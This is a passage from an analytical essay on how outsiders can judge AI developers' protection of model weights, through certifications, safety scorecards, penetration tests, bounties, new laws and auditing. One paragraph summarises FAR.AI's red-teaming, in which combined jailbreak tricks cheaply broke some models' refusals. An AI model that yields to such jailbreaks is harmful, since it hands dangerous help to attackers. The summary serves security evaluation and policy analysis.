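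FedRAMP gives companies less freedom because the US government sets the controls, which become stricter as the data become more sensitive. Providers must also keep reporting flaws after approval. But approval covers only a defined cloud service. When a federal agency uses Claude through Amazon's approved cloud, for instance, the approval doesn't cover Anthropic's research systems.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold all three for their main cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates for their commercial products, and xAI also advertises a SOC 2 report. Because so many of these companies have them, the certificates and reports can't do much to rank them. If 98 per cent of secure developers and 90 per cent of insecure ones had a SOC 2 report, secure developers would be only 1.09 times as likely as insecure ones to have one. Lacking a report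 would be more informative, since insecure developers would be five times as likely to lack one.

The certificates also provide little evidence that a company can keep out state attackers. An assessor checks whether the company runs the listed controls, but doesn't spend a year trying to break in through software flaws that nobody else knows about. Microsoft's cloud services already held all three approvals when Storm-0558 read the State Department's email.

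A SOC 2 report can still help a hospital judge whether a chatbot supplier handles patient records sensibly, because the report usually covers the product the hospital is buying. Anyone interested in model weights would first need to check whether the system described in the report includes where the company stores them.

### What the scorecards measure

The best-known comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For its summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. No indicator specifically covers infrastructure security, although one on reducing risk includes controlling access to models. The institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how the companies assess the hacking risks their models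 pose to others.

It also sent the companies a survey and counted participation as one of the indicators. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. A company with excellent defences would therefore lose marks if it did not reply.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated 12 published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The table shows both sets of overall grades.

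| Company | Future of Life Institute grade (out of 4.3) | Answered the survey | SaferAI framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | C or C+ (2.28) | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | No framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | 16% |
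| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | No framework |
| Amazon | Not graded | Not asked | 18% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not asked | 18% |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. It doesn't grade Amazon or Microsoft, so its grades can't show how the labs compare with those two cloud providers.

The companies rank differently on SaferAI's scores for security alone. Amazon got 74 per cent for its published measures against model theft, Microsoft 49, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, Meta 10 and xAI zero. Amazon's framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names its encryption standards. Anthropic had described its ASL-2 measures in detail but its stricter ASL-3 measures only in outline.

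The companies rank differently again on how clearly they say what their security has to achieve. Meta scored 75 per cent and OpenAI 10, although OpenAI ranked above Meta on published measures. Google DeepMind also scored 75, for tying its targets to RAND's levels. The Emirati company G42 came first with 90. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores rate documents rather than practice. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. Amazon's 74 per cent is therefore good evidence that Amazon explains its security well. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for proving that their measures meet their own targets, and only OpenAI and Anthropic described any substantial outside check of this. The ratings predate version 3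 of Anthropic's policy.

A newer ranking, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. Its name could lead readers to think it ranks infrastructure security. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, combined known tricks into several hundred thousand prompts and looked for methods that worked on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

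These results are useful for assessing misuse, but the testers never tried to enter a company's network or copy its weights. The scores, low for Google and high for Anthropic, therefore don't measure how well Google's security chips and checks on new code work, or how well Anthropic's egress limits do.

Government testers have had more access than FAR.AI. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to their models, to the classifiers that filter requests and answers, and to training data. These researchers were also testing how well the models resist attack, so a good result would mostly be evidence about the models rather than the companies' infrastructure.

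### What a break-in test can show

Penetration testers, whom a company hires to attack its systems, come closer to what a thief would do. They look for failures that aren't on any checklist and combine small weaknesses into a route in. A successful attack shows that the route existed. Cathedral reached Anthropic's staff messages, and no certificate could outweigh that evidence about the systems it entered.

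A failed attack is harder to interpret, because its weight as evidence depends on what the testers were allowed to try. In the earlier example, they could try any route to the weights, and one failure favoured the strong company by 2.25 to 1. If the contract let them attack only the public website, they might succeed at 5 per cent of weak companies and 1 per cent of strong ones. A failure would then favour the strong company by only 99 to 95, or 1.04 to 1.

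A test result is much more useful if it is published with details of where the testers started, what was off limits, how long they had and whether the company's defenders knew about the test. Readers could then compare the test with RAND's classes of attacker. If ten experienced professionals spent several months and $1 million and never reached the weights, that would be direct evidence for SL3, at least against outsiders. A test on the scale of a state operation would need about 100 people for a year, and few companies are likely to commission one.

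Bug bounties run continuously and let many more people look for flaws, but the number of reports is a poor measure of security, since a generous reward attracts more hunters. Some bounties at AI companies cover only the model's behaviour. A developer could provide stronger evidence by putting a dummy file beside its real weights and offering a large public reward to anyone who retrieved it. If nobody claimed the reward for a year, that would be decent evidence that ordinary hackers couldn't reach the weights. It would be weak evidence that spies couldn't, because they would not reveal a way in just to collect the money.

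### What the law now requires

Under the EU's code of practice, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, developers must name the attackers their security is meant to stop. They must protect unreleased weights, make them harder to reach through software interfaces, guard against insiders and check that the defences work. They also report on their models' safety and security to the EU's AI Office and must keep detailed records for at least ten years. This gives the office much better evidence than the public has, though it still depends largely on what the companies write.

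California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any major change within 30 days. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers can redact details to protect trade secrets or their own security.

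The California law does little to reveal thefts. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might never have to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on frameworks. Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent, follow accepted auditing standards, and check whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks. This should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and not follow it. But if the company promises only "appropriate" security, the auditor may have little choice but to agree that the company provided it.

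### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Microsoft and Amazon, which host many of the labs' models, did not sign.

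Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A permanent evaluator could notice when a company relaxed a control after its annual audit. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a step in this direction, but it provides for a review of particular incidents rather than a permanent evaluator.

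The evaluators could provide something close to AAL-3 if they can inspect any system, including the ones that store the weights, and publish without the company's approval. But if they only test new models before release, outsiders will learn almost nothing from them about how well the weights are protected from theft.

### Who pays the auditor, and who sees the findings

Sceptics can reply that access doesn't help much if the company pays the auditor. Auditors failed at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on audit firms depending on a few large clients. AI auditors would find that hard to avoid because there are only a handful of leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already see a problem in the payments that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer their outside testers.

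The paper's remedies include disclosing financial ties, making people wait before they move between auditors and AI companies, and creating a public body to inspect the auditors. These should help, but they don't remove the conflict of interest at AAL-1 and AAL-2, where the company can still pay the auditor. A paid auditor's criticism is therefore more persuasive than its praise, because an auditor that criticizes a client risks losing the next contract.

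Companies also reasonably object that publishing the exceptions to their controls would help thieves. But an auditor can review the exceptions and publish only a conclusion, while the full report goes to the board and perhaps a regulator. Auditors can work on the company's premises with monitored computers, much as lawyers do when one company is considering buying another.

This creates a smaller risk, because every auditor with access to the weights is another person a spy can recruit. That is a good reason to let auditors inspect the controls on the weights without letting them copy the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing all access. The paper suggests that auditors should do as financial auditors do and draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

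### Which evidence is hardest to fake

Partial evidence can still separate the best developers from the worst. For example, a company that leaves a database on the internet without a password has a security problem, and no AAL-3 audit is needed to establish that. Public evidence is much less useful for choosing between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because all three have certificates, published controls and known incidents.

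Combining several weak signs helps only if they are independent. Four independent signs that each favoured a company by 1.5 to 1 would together favour it by about 5 to 1. But when the Future of Life Institute grades frameworks, it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and both organisations rely heavily on what companies publish. Treating their scores as separate confirmation therefore counts some of the same documents twice.

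The table therefore ranks kinds of evidence by how hard they would be for a company with weak security to fake, from hardest to easiest. The order is a judgement, and a badly designed test could rank several places lower.

| Evidence | How a weak company could still look strong |
|---|---|
| Years of full access for several auditors it doesn't pay (AAL-3 or AAL-4) | Deceive all of them, or tamper with their monitoring |
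| A break-in test of every route to the weights, with publication agreed beforehand | Get lucky, or make a special effort during the test |
| A months-long audit of internal records (AAL-2) | Hide problems in systems the auditors don't sample |
| FedRAMP approval | Keep the approved service in order and neglect the rest |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Choose a narrow scope |
| A framework published under a legal duty | Use vague wording, or risk a fine |
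| A grade based on public documents | Write better documents |
| A voluntary pledge or the company's own assurance | Make the statement |

Legally required frameworks should move up the list in Illinois once the annual audits begin, provided the frameworks contain promises specific enough to check.

Admissions, such as Anthropic's that it can't stop sophisticated insiders, are hard to place in this order. They are more credible than most favourable claims, and a company can't easily disguise an intrusion that a customer or researcher discovers. But both kinds of evidence can only lower an outsider's opinion of a company's defences. To show that its defences are strong, a developer has to let someone try to defeat them and accept beforehand that the result will become public.
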